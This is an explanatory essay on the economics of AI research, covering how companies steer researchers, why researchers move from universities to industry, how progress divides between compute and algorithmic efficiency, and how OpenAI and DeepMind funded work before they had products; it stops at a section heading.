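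Staff at frontier developers also work with models months ahead of those available to the public, according to Frazier (2026) in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay he wrote with Bharat Chandar. Both academics still chose not to work there. They warn that as companies draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Public service mattered more than curiosity in their decision. Their choices are weak evidence of what an engineer who trains models would do, because Frazier works on law and policy and Chandar is an economist, and because people who happily accept jobs at AI companies seldom publish essays about it.

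An engineer whose method needs a very large training run can't easily work outside the companies that own the machines. But if she joins one, she will have to persuade a manager that her question is worth the cost of the run.

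## How companies direct researchers' work

A manager who decides which experiments get processors seldom has to tell researchers what to study. Suppose the engineer joins a company that trains large language models and soon has two ideas for experiments. One might show why the model loses track of long documents, a problem customers complain about. The other, which interests her more, might show why the model learns some facts much earlier in training than others. Her manager gives the first idea 2,000 processors for a month and lets her try the second on whatever machines are idle at weekends. After a year, she has learned a lot about how the model handles long documents but has barely started on the question that interests her more.

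A company begins to influence a researcher's work before she arrives, when it chooses her over candidates who prefer other problems. It also decides whether she may publish her findings and which results will earn her a bonus. If the company wants a model that handles long documents, for example, and that problem already interests her, she may hardly notice the company's influence.

### What it costs to choose the problem

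Researchers who dislike losing control of their work will want more pay to give it up. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, work out when an employer should pay the extra. In their model, a university is an employer that promises to leave scientists in control of their work, much as Carnegie Mellon did with Hinton. A company can't credibly make the same promise, because an owner who sees a more profitable path will insist on it, for instance by buying only the equipment it requires.

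A line of research in the model has several stages, and it ends in a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical path, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative path, which does nothing for the product. She finds out which she prefers only after studying the problem, and the chance that she prefers the practical path is α. She will work for a wage R if she can choose freely, but wants an extra z if she has to take the path she likes less. A university therefore pays R. A company always insists on the practical path, so it must pay

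R + (1 − α)z

because 1 − α is the chance that it will make her do something she would rather not.

Let W stand for the value of completing the current stage, which at the last stage is V. The employer's expected gain from the stage is then

company: pW − R − (1 − α)z

university: αpW − R

The company does better whenever pW is greater than z. W is small at an early stage, because much can still go wrong, and it grows with each success. It can therefore make sense for a university to start a line of research and a company to finish it, but never the other way round.

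Suppose there are three stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success on the practical path, and the product is worth $10 million. A free scientist has a 0.4 chance of choosing the practical path, so a university succeeds at each stage with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It pays a wage of $0.1 million per stage. The company pays a premium of $1 million on top, which means that z is about $1.67 million. Working backwards from the product gives these expected gains, in millions of dollars:

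| Stage | Value of success | Company | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 10 | 0.5 × 10 − 1.1 = 3.9 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Second | 3.9 | 0.5 × 3.9 − 1.1 = 0.85 | 0.2 × 3.9 − 0.1 = 0.68 |
| First | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.85 − 1.1 = −0.675 | 0.2 × 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.07 |

A university should do the first stage and a company the other two. A company on its own would never start, because it would expect to lose $675,000. A university on its own shouldn't start either, because its scientists would turn to other work so often in the later stages that it would expect to lose about $44,000 across all three stages.

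If the product were worth $20 million, the company would do very slightly better than the university even at the first stage. Companies that expect enormous profits from general AI therefore have a reason to take on early research that they might once have left to universities. The model includes only wages, but computing costs could also keep universities out. If the first stage also needed $100,000 of computing, the university's expected gain of $70,000 would become a loss, and with a $10 million product, neither the university nor the company would start the research.

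Real companies leave their researchers some freedom, and Aghion and colleagues extend the model to allow for this. An owner must make an effort to find out which path is practical, and otherwise has to let the scientist choose. That effort is worth more as research gets closer to a product, so companies should allow some freedom early on and give firmer directions later. 3M and Google, for example, apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests.

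In another extension, the alternative path sometimes leads to a completely new line of research. A company will still ignore that path if the new line is too far from a product to justify company wages, even if a university could have pursued it productively. This implies that an idea will develop more narrowly once a company owns it. Aghion and colleagues offer only weak evidence for this prediction. In a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one changed its main line of business, and they admit that this is hardly a sharp test.

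### Researchers who left universities

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades by linking their publications to confidential Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings. They defined AI researchers as people who had published more papers in AI, or a closely related subject, than in any other field. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019.

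Pay for the top AI researchers rose much faster in industry than in universities. In 2015 dollars, the pay needed to be in the top 1 per cent in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while in universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, and would be larger if the records included unexercised share options. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22 per cent after inflation, though probably in part because the growing field included more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

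A premium of $1.5 million is hard to explain as compensation for lost freedom, since Stern's biologists gave up only about 20 to 30 per cent of their salaries for scientific work. The model of Aghion and colleagues assumes an unlimited supply of scientists, so companies in it never have to outbid one another, whereas AI companies do. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay that first appeared in Nature, mentions a reported Meta offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years. Much of that money goes toward keeping him from working for a competitor.

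Young researchers were the most likely to leave universities. Among those under 40, moves to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6 per cent a year to 3.8 per cent after 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer. Moves to other employers stayed flat. The timing suggests that the new method, which worked better with more data and computing, made companies that had plenty of both more attractive to researchers or keener to hire them. But Akcigit and colleagues counted a company as established only if it was more than 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, so they would have counted a move to OpenAI among the moves to other employers.

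Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with others who moved between universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so they are more alike than people who leave and people who stay in their jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing 65 per cent fewer papers and obtaining 530 per cent more patents than would be expected from the comparison group. At those rates, a researcher who would otherwise have produced 20 papers and one patent would produce seven papers and about six patents. Moving to industry also brought 63 per cent higher earnings than moving within academia.

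The two groups' output had followed similar trends before they moved, so the drop in papers did not simply continue an earlier decline. But the researchers chose where to go. Someone who is tired of writing papers has a good reason to join a company, and would probably have written fewer papers anyway. The comparison can't separate this loss of interest from the employer's influence.

The patents are also ambiguous, because a company has lawyers to file them and a reason to do so, and might patent work that a university would only have published. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including the health-care organisations that many older researchers joined. The moves in the comparison took place between 2004 and 2018. They are good evidence of what tended to happen when AI researchers left universities, but not of how a frontier developer treats its staff in 2026.

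More recent figures suggest that the flow into industry has levelled off, at least for new graduates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and that 62.75 per cent of the 2024 graduates went to industry and 31.59 per cent to academia. Industry's share had peaked at 77 per cent in 2022, according to *AI in Academia*, Wally Boston's blog post on the report.

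For every 100 graduates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and industry hired about 77 in each year. Industry's share therefore fell, although Stanford HAI describes it as flat. Universities took in the extra graduates, perhaps because more graduates wanted to stay or because companies already had as many new researchers as they wanted.

### How a conference paper becomes a job application

A company can supervise its researchers much less if it hires people who already like the problems it wants solved, and academic conferences help it find them. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 150,000 computer scientists, using their publications and the job histories on their online profiles. Three years after finishing a doctorate, about 5 per cent of the 2005 graduates worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM,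 compared with 11 per cent of the 2020 graduates. The share in tenure-track university posts, which can lead to a permanent job, fell from 26 to 15 per cent.

Researchers who had published at AI conferences were more likely to join these six companies. The companies may have valued the papers, or people who wanted such jobs may also have tended to write AI papers. To separate these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes rejected submissions and reviewers' scores public. They looked at authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, excluded those already working for the six companies, and followed the careers of accepted and rejected authors.

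A straight comparison would be unfair, because accepted authors had usually written better papers. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore estimated each author's chance of acceptance, q, from the paper's scores and the author's age, education, earlier jobs and earlier publications. They then gave each rejected author a weight of

q / (1 − q)

Suppose 100 authors each have a 75 per cent chance of acceptance and another 100 each have a 20 per cent chance. On average, the conference accepts 75 from the first group and 20 from the second. The 25 it rejects from the first group each get a weight of 3, so they count as 75. The 80 it rejects from the second group each get a weight of a quarter, so they count as 20. The weighted group of rejected authors then has the same mix of strong and weak papers as the accepted group.

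In this comparison, an accepted paper raised an author's chance of working for one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points in the third year. Among these early-career authors, acceptance made men more likely to join these companies but gave women no lasting advantage in doing so. It made women about 7 points more likely to have a tenure-track post within two years, with no similar effect for men.

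This comparison is more convincing because the fate of papers with middling scores depended partly on luck in which editor handled them. In a 2014 experiment at another leading conference, a second review under a different editor rejected 60 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted. Still, the weights can balance only what Miserocchi and colleagues measured. Even after weighting, accepted papers scored an average of 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale. Editors may also have seen promise in some of them that recruiters would have noticed even if the conference had rejected the papers.

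If the remaining differences don't affect the result, acceptance itself caused large companies to hire people they would otherwise have missed or passed over. Companies also pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to meet authors. A student who wants her paper accepted purely for the recognition is therefore also presenting her work to potential employers.

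Selecting people this way makes control cheaper. A scientist's paper is a fairly good clue to which path they will enjoy, although Aghion and colleagues assume that nobody can tell in advance. If a company in the earlier example used papers to find scientists with a 0.8 chance of preferring the practical path, instead of 0.4, the premium it paid for lost freedom would fall from $1 million to about $330,000, and it would have to overrule them much less often. But the ICLR comparison covers only where people work, so it can't show how much freedom they had there.

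### Fewer papers, more secrets

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers published about 57 per cent fewer papers a year than would be expected from the record of those who had moved to tenure-track posts. Their AI papers fell by about 46 per cent and papers in other areas of computer science by about 65 per cent. From this they estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, and nearly 2,000 in other areas, because researchers choose these companies over universities.

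This part of the study has no element of chance like a lucky or unlucky editor, so Miserocchi and colleagues treat their estimate with caution. The researchers who joined the companies had been publishing more and more beforehand, especially in AI. If they were working unusually hard to get hired, their output would have dropped afterwards anyway, and the estimate is too high. If they would have kept publishing more at a university, it is too low. In addition, the comparison group had to publish to keep their jobs, so the gap partly reflects how strongly universities reward papers.

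When a researcher at a company doesn't publish, the company may have kept her result secret or moved her to product work, or she may prefer building things to writing about them. These cases affect progress differently. A secret result can still improve the company's models, although outsiders can't use it. If the researcher spends her time on a sales dashboard, there may be no result at all. Paper counts can't be used to distinguish these cases, and a rise in patents helps only a little, because a patent makes an invention public while restricting who may use it. Companies can also keep methods secret without affecting either count.

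Other evidence suggests that secrecy has increased a great deal. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025 that Stanford HAI lists, 80 were released without their training code, and only four had fully open training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data they trained them on or how long the training took. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back generative AI papers for up to six months if it considered them strategically important.

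A company can make up for some of the recognition researchers lose when their work is kept secret, either with money or with the admiration of a few thousand colleagues who are allowed to see it. But outsiders may have to rediscover the same method at their own expense, which can slow the whole field even while it helps the company stay ahead.

### Whether companies narrow the field

In a study first released in 2020, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos compared the topics of AI papers from companies and universities. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics and concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing. Company researchers paid less attention to other approaches and to uses such as health care. This matches the prediction of Aghion and colleagues' model, but companies may simply have hired people who already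 worked on deep learning.

Studies that follow the same people before and after a move deal with this problem better. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found that scholars produced less novel work after moving to industry, according to Akcigit and colleagues. The people who leave are often those universities would most like to keep. Jurowetzki's team built a statistical model from nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than average researchers ten years into theirs, according to Schneier on Security. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of either one alone.

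Narrower research can still be influential. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, compared with people who took university posts, those who joined the six companies became more likely to write papers that were among the most cited in AI, and less likely to write most-cited papers in other areas. Their AI output fell least in language processing, where companies had the machines and data that universities lacked. The companies seem to have redirected some of their researchers' effort towards work that was useful to the business and important to other scientists.

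Concentrating researchers on one method could speed up progress or slow it down. If a hundred people all work on the method that currently works best, they will probably improve it faster than if half of them were exploring alternatives. But they will also be slower to notice if an alternative is better, as neural networks eventually turned out to be.

### When research and products compete

Disputes over computing power show which work a company puts first. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned the following May. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

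This is one side's account, from someone explaining why he had left. It suggests that the team's leaders had little control over computing even after a public promise. But their research was meant to make AI safer, and OpenAI could have moved computing from the team to work on making its models more capable. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that product work slows capability progress.

Yann LeCun's departure from Meta was more directly about how to make AI more capable. LeCun had founded the company's research laboratory, FAIR, and had argued for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2025 Meta put much of its money and many of its newest recruits into a separate group that built large language models. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, some at FAIR, and in November LeCun announced he was leaving to start a company based on his own approach.

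LeCun was famous enough to seek investors for research that his employer had not made its priority. The engineer with two ideas probably couldn't do this. She could move to a university and study the second idea on a much smaller model, or stay where she is and hope customers start to complain about the problem it addresses.

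## How much progress comes from ideas and how much from computing power

If the engineer moves to a university, she keeps her idea but loses most of her computing power. How much this slows AI down depends on where improvements come from. If they come mostly from bigger training runs, the people who pay for those runs set the pace. If they come mostly from ideas that someone can find on a cheap machine, curious individuals could keep AI improving even after investors lost interest. Ideas may also matter a great deal but researchers may need expensive machines to find or test them.

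### Dividing up the growth

Suppose that in one year training compute grows fivefold and better methods and data make it three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows fifteenfold. The easiest way to divide the credit is to count doublings. Fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings and threefold growth is about 1.6, which together make the 3.9 doublings in fifteenfold growth. Logarithms give the same answer more exactly:

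compute's share = log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) ≈ 59 per cent

If efficiency grows sixfold instead, compute's share falls to

log 5 / (log 5 + log 6) ≈ 47 per cent

Counting doublings also fits how models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 tests on a single scale of capability. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so doubling the compute raised the score of a large run about as much as that of a small one.

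The next table gives compute's share of the growth for a range of plausible rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows 4-fold | Compute grows 5-fold | Compute grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 3-fold | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| 6-fold | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 41% | 44% |

The share of progress credited to compute depends much more on the estimate of efficiency than on the estimate of compute growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold. Estimates of efficiency vary far more, and depending on which one is used, compute gets most of the credit or less than half.

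### Where the efficiency rates come from

The threefold rate is roughly what the eight-month halving time from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues comes to over a year. They started from a formula for a language model's error when it predicts text:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Making the model bigger or adding text reduces the error, but each further increase reduces it by less. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods increase the effect of each adjustable number and each word of text at a steady yearly rate, and looked for the rates that best fitted the models in their data.

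Developers adopted better methods and bought more machines at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which reduced the error. The formula also treats every developer as having equally good methods on any given date, which is false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the estimate badly and that growth might be as much as nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data gave a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

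For the sixfold rate, the 2025 study used families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within such a family, any improvement from one size to the next should come from compute alone. The estimate then uses a simple equation:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with a given increase in compute, and b measures everything else. For the frontier models in the data, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so efficiency rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

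But Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The first gave a fivefold gain, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold. Nobody knows why the third family is so different. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates across the families ranged from no gain to fiftyfold. Compute's share of the growth would be 54 per cent if we used only the second family and 35 per cent if we used only the third.

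The tenfold rate in the table is one writer's best guess, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, and is meant to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. The 2.1-fold rate comes from the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. The four rates cover different periods and kinds of improvement, so averaging them would be a mistake.

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor reduced a model's prediction error, averaging over the different orders in which the factors could be added. By this method, larger models and more text accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and for 81 per cent of the improvement between a typical network of 2012 and GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. This supports the view that compute contributed more than ideas in those years, though a factor's share of the reduction in prediction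 error needn't match its share of the growth in effective compute.

### What counts as compute, and what counts as efficiency

Compute and efficiency both depend on money and on clever people.

Developers get more compute partly by spending more and partly because chips improve. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these multiply to about 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips. Higher spending would then account for roughly 45 per cent of the growth in effective compute if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 36 per cent if it grows sixfold. The rest comes from ideas, including those of many chip designers who have never trained a language model.

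But the efficiency half includes a lot of spending. Researchers usually calculate efficiency as the improvement that compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the part of a country's growth left over after counting its workers and machines. The remainder includes anything that makes models better without a bigger training run, such as better data, and good data is expensive. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for their models.

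Some of the efficiency also depends on someone else's large training run. A developer can train a small model to copy the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT and needed only 3 per cent as much compute to train. But that 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from, so the idea of distillation doesn't account for the thirtyfold saving on its own.

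Figures for training compute can omit some of a company's spending because they usually cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on all research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A calculation based only on final runs would attribute all of GPT-5's improvement to efficiency and leave out the increased spending.

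### Why the shares don't prove cause

Even perfect figures on the growth of effective compute would not show how much of that growth would have happened if developers had stopped buying machines, because the value of an idea can depend on the size of the machine.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme case to make this point. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the methods, and suppose that

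capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever is smaller. Say that A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Better methods make no difference, since the developer already has better methods than it has the compute to use. If it doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 20 × 20 = 400. The usual calculation would credit half of this fourfold gain to compute and the other half to algorithmic progress, although nobody has had a new idea.

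Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language models became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text for 3.7, and everything else they included for about 2.6. Because the first two gains depend on the size of the training run, the same ideas might have improved efficiency only about twentyfold at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount of computation by modern standards. On these figures, a student with a small machine gained much less from those eleven years of research than a company did, although both could read the same papers.

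The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model one starts from. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word, need about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer for the same performance, whatever their size. Their saving over the older LSTM design, however, grows by about 63 per cent a year as developers train larger models.

These results are less certain than the precise figures suggest. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, a very small fraction of what commercial models have. Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers well but have hardly tried with large LSTMs, so more effort might narrow the gap between the two. The experiments also did not measure gains from data or from the newer methods that teach models to reason at length. The total gain of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times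 smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies for roughly the same period.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation for the dependence on scale. Researchers may have developed methods that work best on large machines because they knew larger machines were coming. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have looked for methods that work well on small machines, and found some. In that case, the twentyfold gain doesn't show that curious people with little money can't achieve much. They may have spent a decade using methods that others designed for people with more money. The suggestion is reasonable but hard to test, because the researchers who might have looked for methods suited to small machines were mostly working on large models.

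Ideas can also be the reason developers buy compute. Nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a very large LSTM if doubling its size had brought disappointing gains. Ho and colleagues point out that the Transformer may have given developers a productive way to use more compute, so some of the gains credited to compute may be due to the idea. Developers might have bought far fewer machines without the Transformer, which would have been much less useful without those machines. Removing either one might therefore have eliminated well over half of the progress.

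### Whether good ideas can be found cheaply

The two big gains in the reconstruction have very different histories. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger version of the original Transformer on eight graphics processors in three and a half days. They had certainly used more computing power on earlier attempts, but the idea already looked good on a machine that a well-funded university department could have bought.

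The better balance between model size and the amount of training text was much harder to find on a small budget. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between the two, and it put too much into model size. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. On small runs, the wrong rule and the right one give nearly the same results, so a curious student with one graphics card could have suspected the mistake but would have struggled to prove it. DeepMind published the correction in 2022, after training more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion adjustable numbers.

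Peter Barnett looked at a wider range of ideas in 2025. He catalogued 36 innovations used to train two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight Nvidia H100 processors. This is encouraging for people without much money, but the count treats all innovations equally, and a few may account for most of the gain. Among the innovations that needed a lot of compute, the amount used was doubling every year.

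Companies' spending suggests that finding ideas is expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

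Some of the nine dollars paid for artificial training data and for models that OpenAI never released, rather than for testing ideas. Experiments also tend to leave processors idle while researchers fix mistakes or wait for the next run, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. The $5 billion total for OpenAI is also uncertain. Epoch AI took it from press reports on documents for investors, which included a forecast for the last quarter of the year, and had to guess how OpenAI spread some of the costs over time.

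Still, a company has good reason to run so many experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Suppose the engineer and her colleagues have 100 ideas for a better training method. Testing each on a small model costs $1,000, or $100,000 in total. The best 20 go on to a medium-sized test at $100,000 each, which costs $2 million. Four of those do well enough to get a large test at $5 million each, which costs another $20 million, and two work. A university could have paid for the first round, but it would then have had no way of knowing which two of the 20 promising ideas to keep.

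The bill is also higher because the company is in a hurry. It could run the same tests for less if it waited three years for chips to become cheaper, but a rival might find the two good ideas in the meantime. Research spending at a frontier developer is therefore better evidence of the cost of finding ideas quickly than of the minimum cost of finding them.

Once one developer has spent money finding out what works, others can use the result for much less. A developer that is behind can read papers, hear rumours, copy a leading model's answers, or just learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share for final runs drops to 12.2 per cent without counting its video models. Three companies are too few to tell whether the prediction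 holds.

### What a university can afford

Denain and Wu's method also gives a rough idea of the gap between universities and companies. They estimate the cost of a run as

cost = operations / (chip speed × share of speed used × 3,600) × price per hour

Training a notable language model in 2023 took 1.3 × 10²² operations. This would cost about $29,000 on chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at a quarter of their top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and many research groups could afford that. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, at one point the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost $1.1 billion at the same price.

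So universities can afford to do things that only companies did a few years ago, and better methods let them get better results. But they can't keep up with the leading companies' computing power. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that the compute used in Google's largest published training run grew about ten millionfold between 2012 and 2023. OpenAI's and Meta's grew about a millionfold in six years, while the compute for notable systems in general grew about four thousandfold over the same length of time. The companies' budgets have kept rising since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

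In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues examined how this gap had affected research. Academic-only teams had become less common in the fields that need the most compute, especially research on the large general-purpose models that other systems build on. More academics were working with models that companies had trained and released. This lets them study a large model without paying to train it, as long as companies keep releasing such models. But a finished model is of limited use for questions that require changing the training itself, like the engineer's question about why a model learns some facts earlier than others.

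### Who builds the models and who has the ideas

Companies now build nearly all the best-known models. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI lists, companies made 87 on their own and another five with universities. Universities made one on their own. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand because they set a record, are historically important or are widely cited. It doesn't cover every model, and it leaves out researchers who publish an important method without training a notable model.

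Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. The 92 per cent for 2025 is industry's share of notable models, not the largest ones, so the lower figure does not mean that companies' share has fallen.

Cottier and colleagues tried to trace the origins of the methods used in large language models. They took a list of innovations from a survey of these models, looked for the first paper to describe each one, and checked which innovations the developers of the ten largest documented language models had adopted by June 2023. Google, OpenAI and Meta were responsible for most of the innovations. These developers had adopted Google's innovations most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often.

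This counts against the view that universities supply the ideas and companies only pay to scale them up. However, the method favours companies in several ways. Google and Meta built some of the ten models, and a team may prefer methods its colleagues invented. The survey covered recent improvements to language models, so it was unlikely to count the older work they depend on, such as backpropagation. It also counts an innovation as a company's if the company's name is on the paper, even when most of the authors worked elsewhere.

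In a 2024 study, Lizhen Liang, Han Zhuang, James Zou and Daniel Acuna compared 25 years of academic and industry papers. All-industry teams were several times more likely to produce a model that set a new record, and their papers were more likely to be highly cited. All-university teams published most of the research, and their papers were several times more likely to be unconventional, for example in how they combined earlier work. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Mixed teams resembled industry teams, and their work was less novel than that of academic teams.

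The study's comparison supports the claim that universities explore more widely than companies. It doesn't show that universities have the ideas and companies make them work, since a paper may be unusual because its idea is bad. Neural networks were an unconventional choice in 1975, but so were many approaches that nobody remembers. Wider exploration matters a lot if the next big gain comes from something that currently looks unpromising, but very little if it comes from doing the same thing with ten times the compute.

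### What an employer's name can tell us

A defender of the curiosity view can object to all of these counts, because a Google affiliation on a paper shows who paid the researchers but not why they did the work. Someone may join Google for its computing power and then spend five years on a problem she would happily have studied for half the salary. A university affiliation doesn't prove curiosity either, since a student may be trying to get a job at Google.

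The objection is right, and layer normalisation, one of the innovations that Cottier and colleagues credit to Google, illustrates it. This 2016 method keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, which helped make large Transformers trainable. Two of its three authors listed only the University of Toronto as their employer, and the third, Hinton, listed both Toronto and Google. A count by employer therefore adds even the work of someone as plainly curious as Hinton to Google's contribution to AI.

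Knowing who employed the researchers helps show whose money the work needed, but only if the cost is also known. A good university could have paid for the eight processors that trained the first Transformer. The idea's origin at Google suggests that the company had hired the right people and let them try it, and perhaps that they had better colleagues and data there. It doesn't show that only a company could have afforded the work. No university could have paid $1.1 billion for a training run the size of Grok 4's, so that run needed a company's money, even if the researchers would have worked without pay.

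## Whether capability keeps rising without commercial release

xAI needed a great deal of money to train Grok 4, but it could have trained the model and never sold it. Companies sometimes do keep finished models to themselves, and a few have spent years on research with nothing to sell. If AI systems improve in those conditions, a developer doesn't have to release one model in order to build the next. Whether anybody would pay for the next one without expecting sales eventually is a harder question.

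Suppose the engineer's company finishes a model that writes software. If it sells the model, it gets present revenue from customers' payments and user feedback from their complaints and corrections. Investors may also put in money because of expected revenue, the sales they think later models will bring. The company's own staff can also use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

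If the company never releases the model, it loses the payments and the feedback. But its investors may still expect later models to sell, and its staff can keep using this one, which may offset part of the loss.

### OpenAI and DeepMind before they had products

OpenAI had no commercial product from its founding in 2015 until June 2020. Donors gave about $130 million for its early work and received no shares. In 2017 its researchers built a program that beat professional players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and in 2018 they trained the first GPT language model. The Dota program learned by playing against copies of itself, so customers weren't needed to reveal its failures.

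Donations could cover OpenAI's work in 2017 because it was cheap. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its total costs, according to its tax filing. DeepMind, backed by Google, spent about $442 million in the same year, roughly 14 times OpenAI's total.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with about 13 times as many parameters as the first GPT. When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, with over 100 times as many as GPT-2, OpenAI had still not sold access to any model. By then, however, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, wanting something in return, and had supplied the computers for training GPT-3. It took an exclusive licence to the model that September.

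DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 with money from venture capitalists and Musk, who later said he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than for the return. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that learned seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen and beat a human expert at three of them. Google bought the company the next month for a reported £400 million. The venture capitalists did not need DeepMind to find customers, because Google was willing to buy the company for its research.

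Under Google, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which won the contest to predict protein shapes by a wide margin in 2020. Google sold neither. DeepMind reported losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, which its parent company could cover from advertising. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, but nearly all its revenue came from other companies in the same group, which used some of its work, for example to save electricity in Google's data centres. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group built the Gemini models that Google now sells.

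For nine years, Google's advertising paid for AI research that earned almost nothing from outside customers. A developer can do without AI sales if it belongs to a company with another very profitable business. But Google could expect to use the research commercially, and eventually it did.

### What Google lost by waiting

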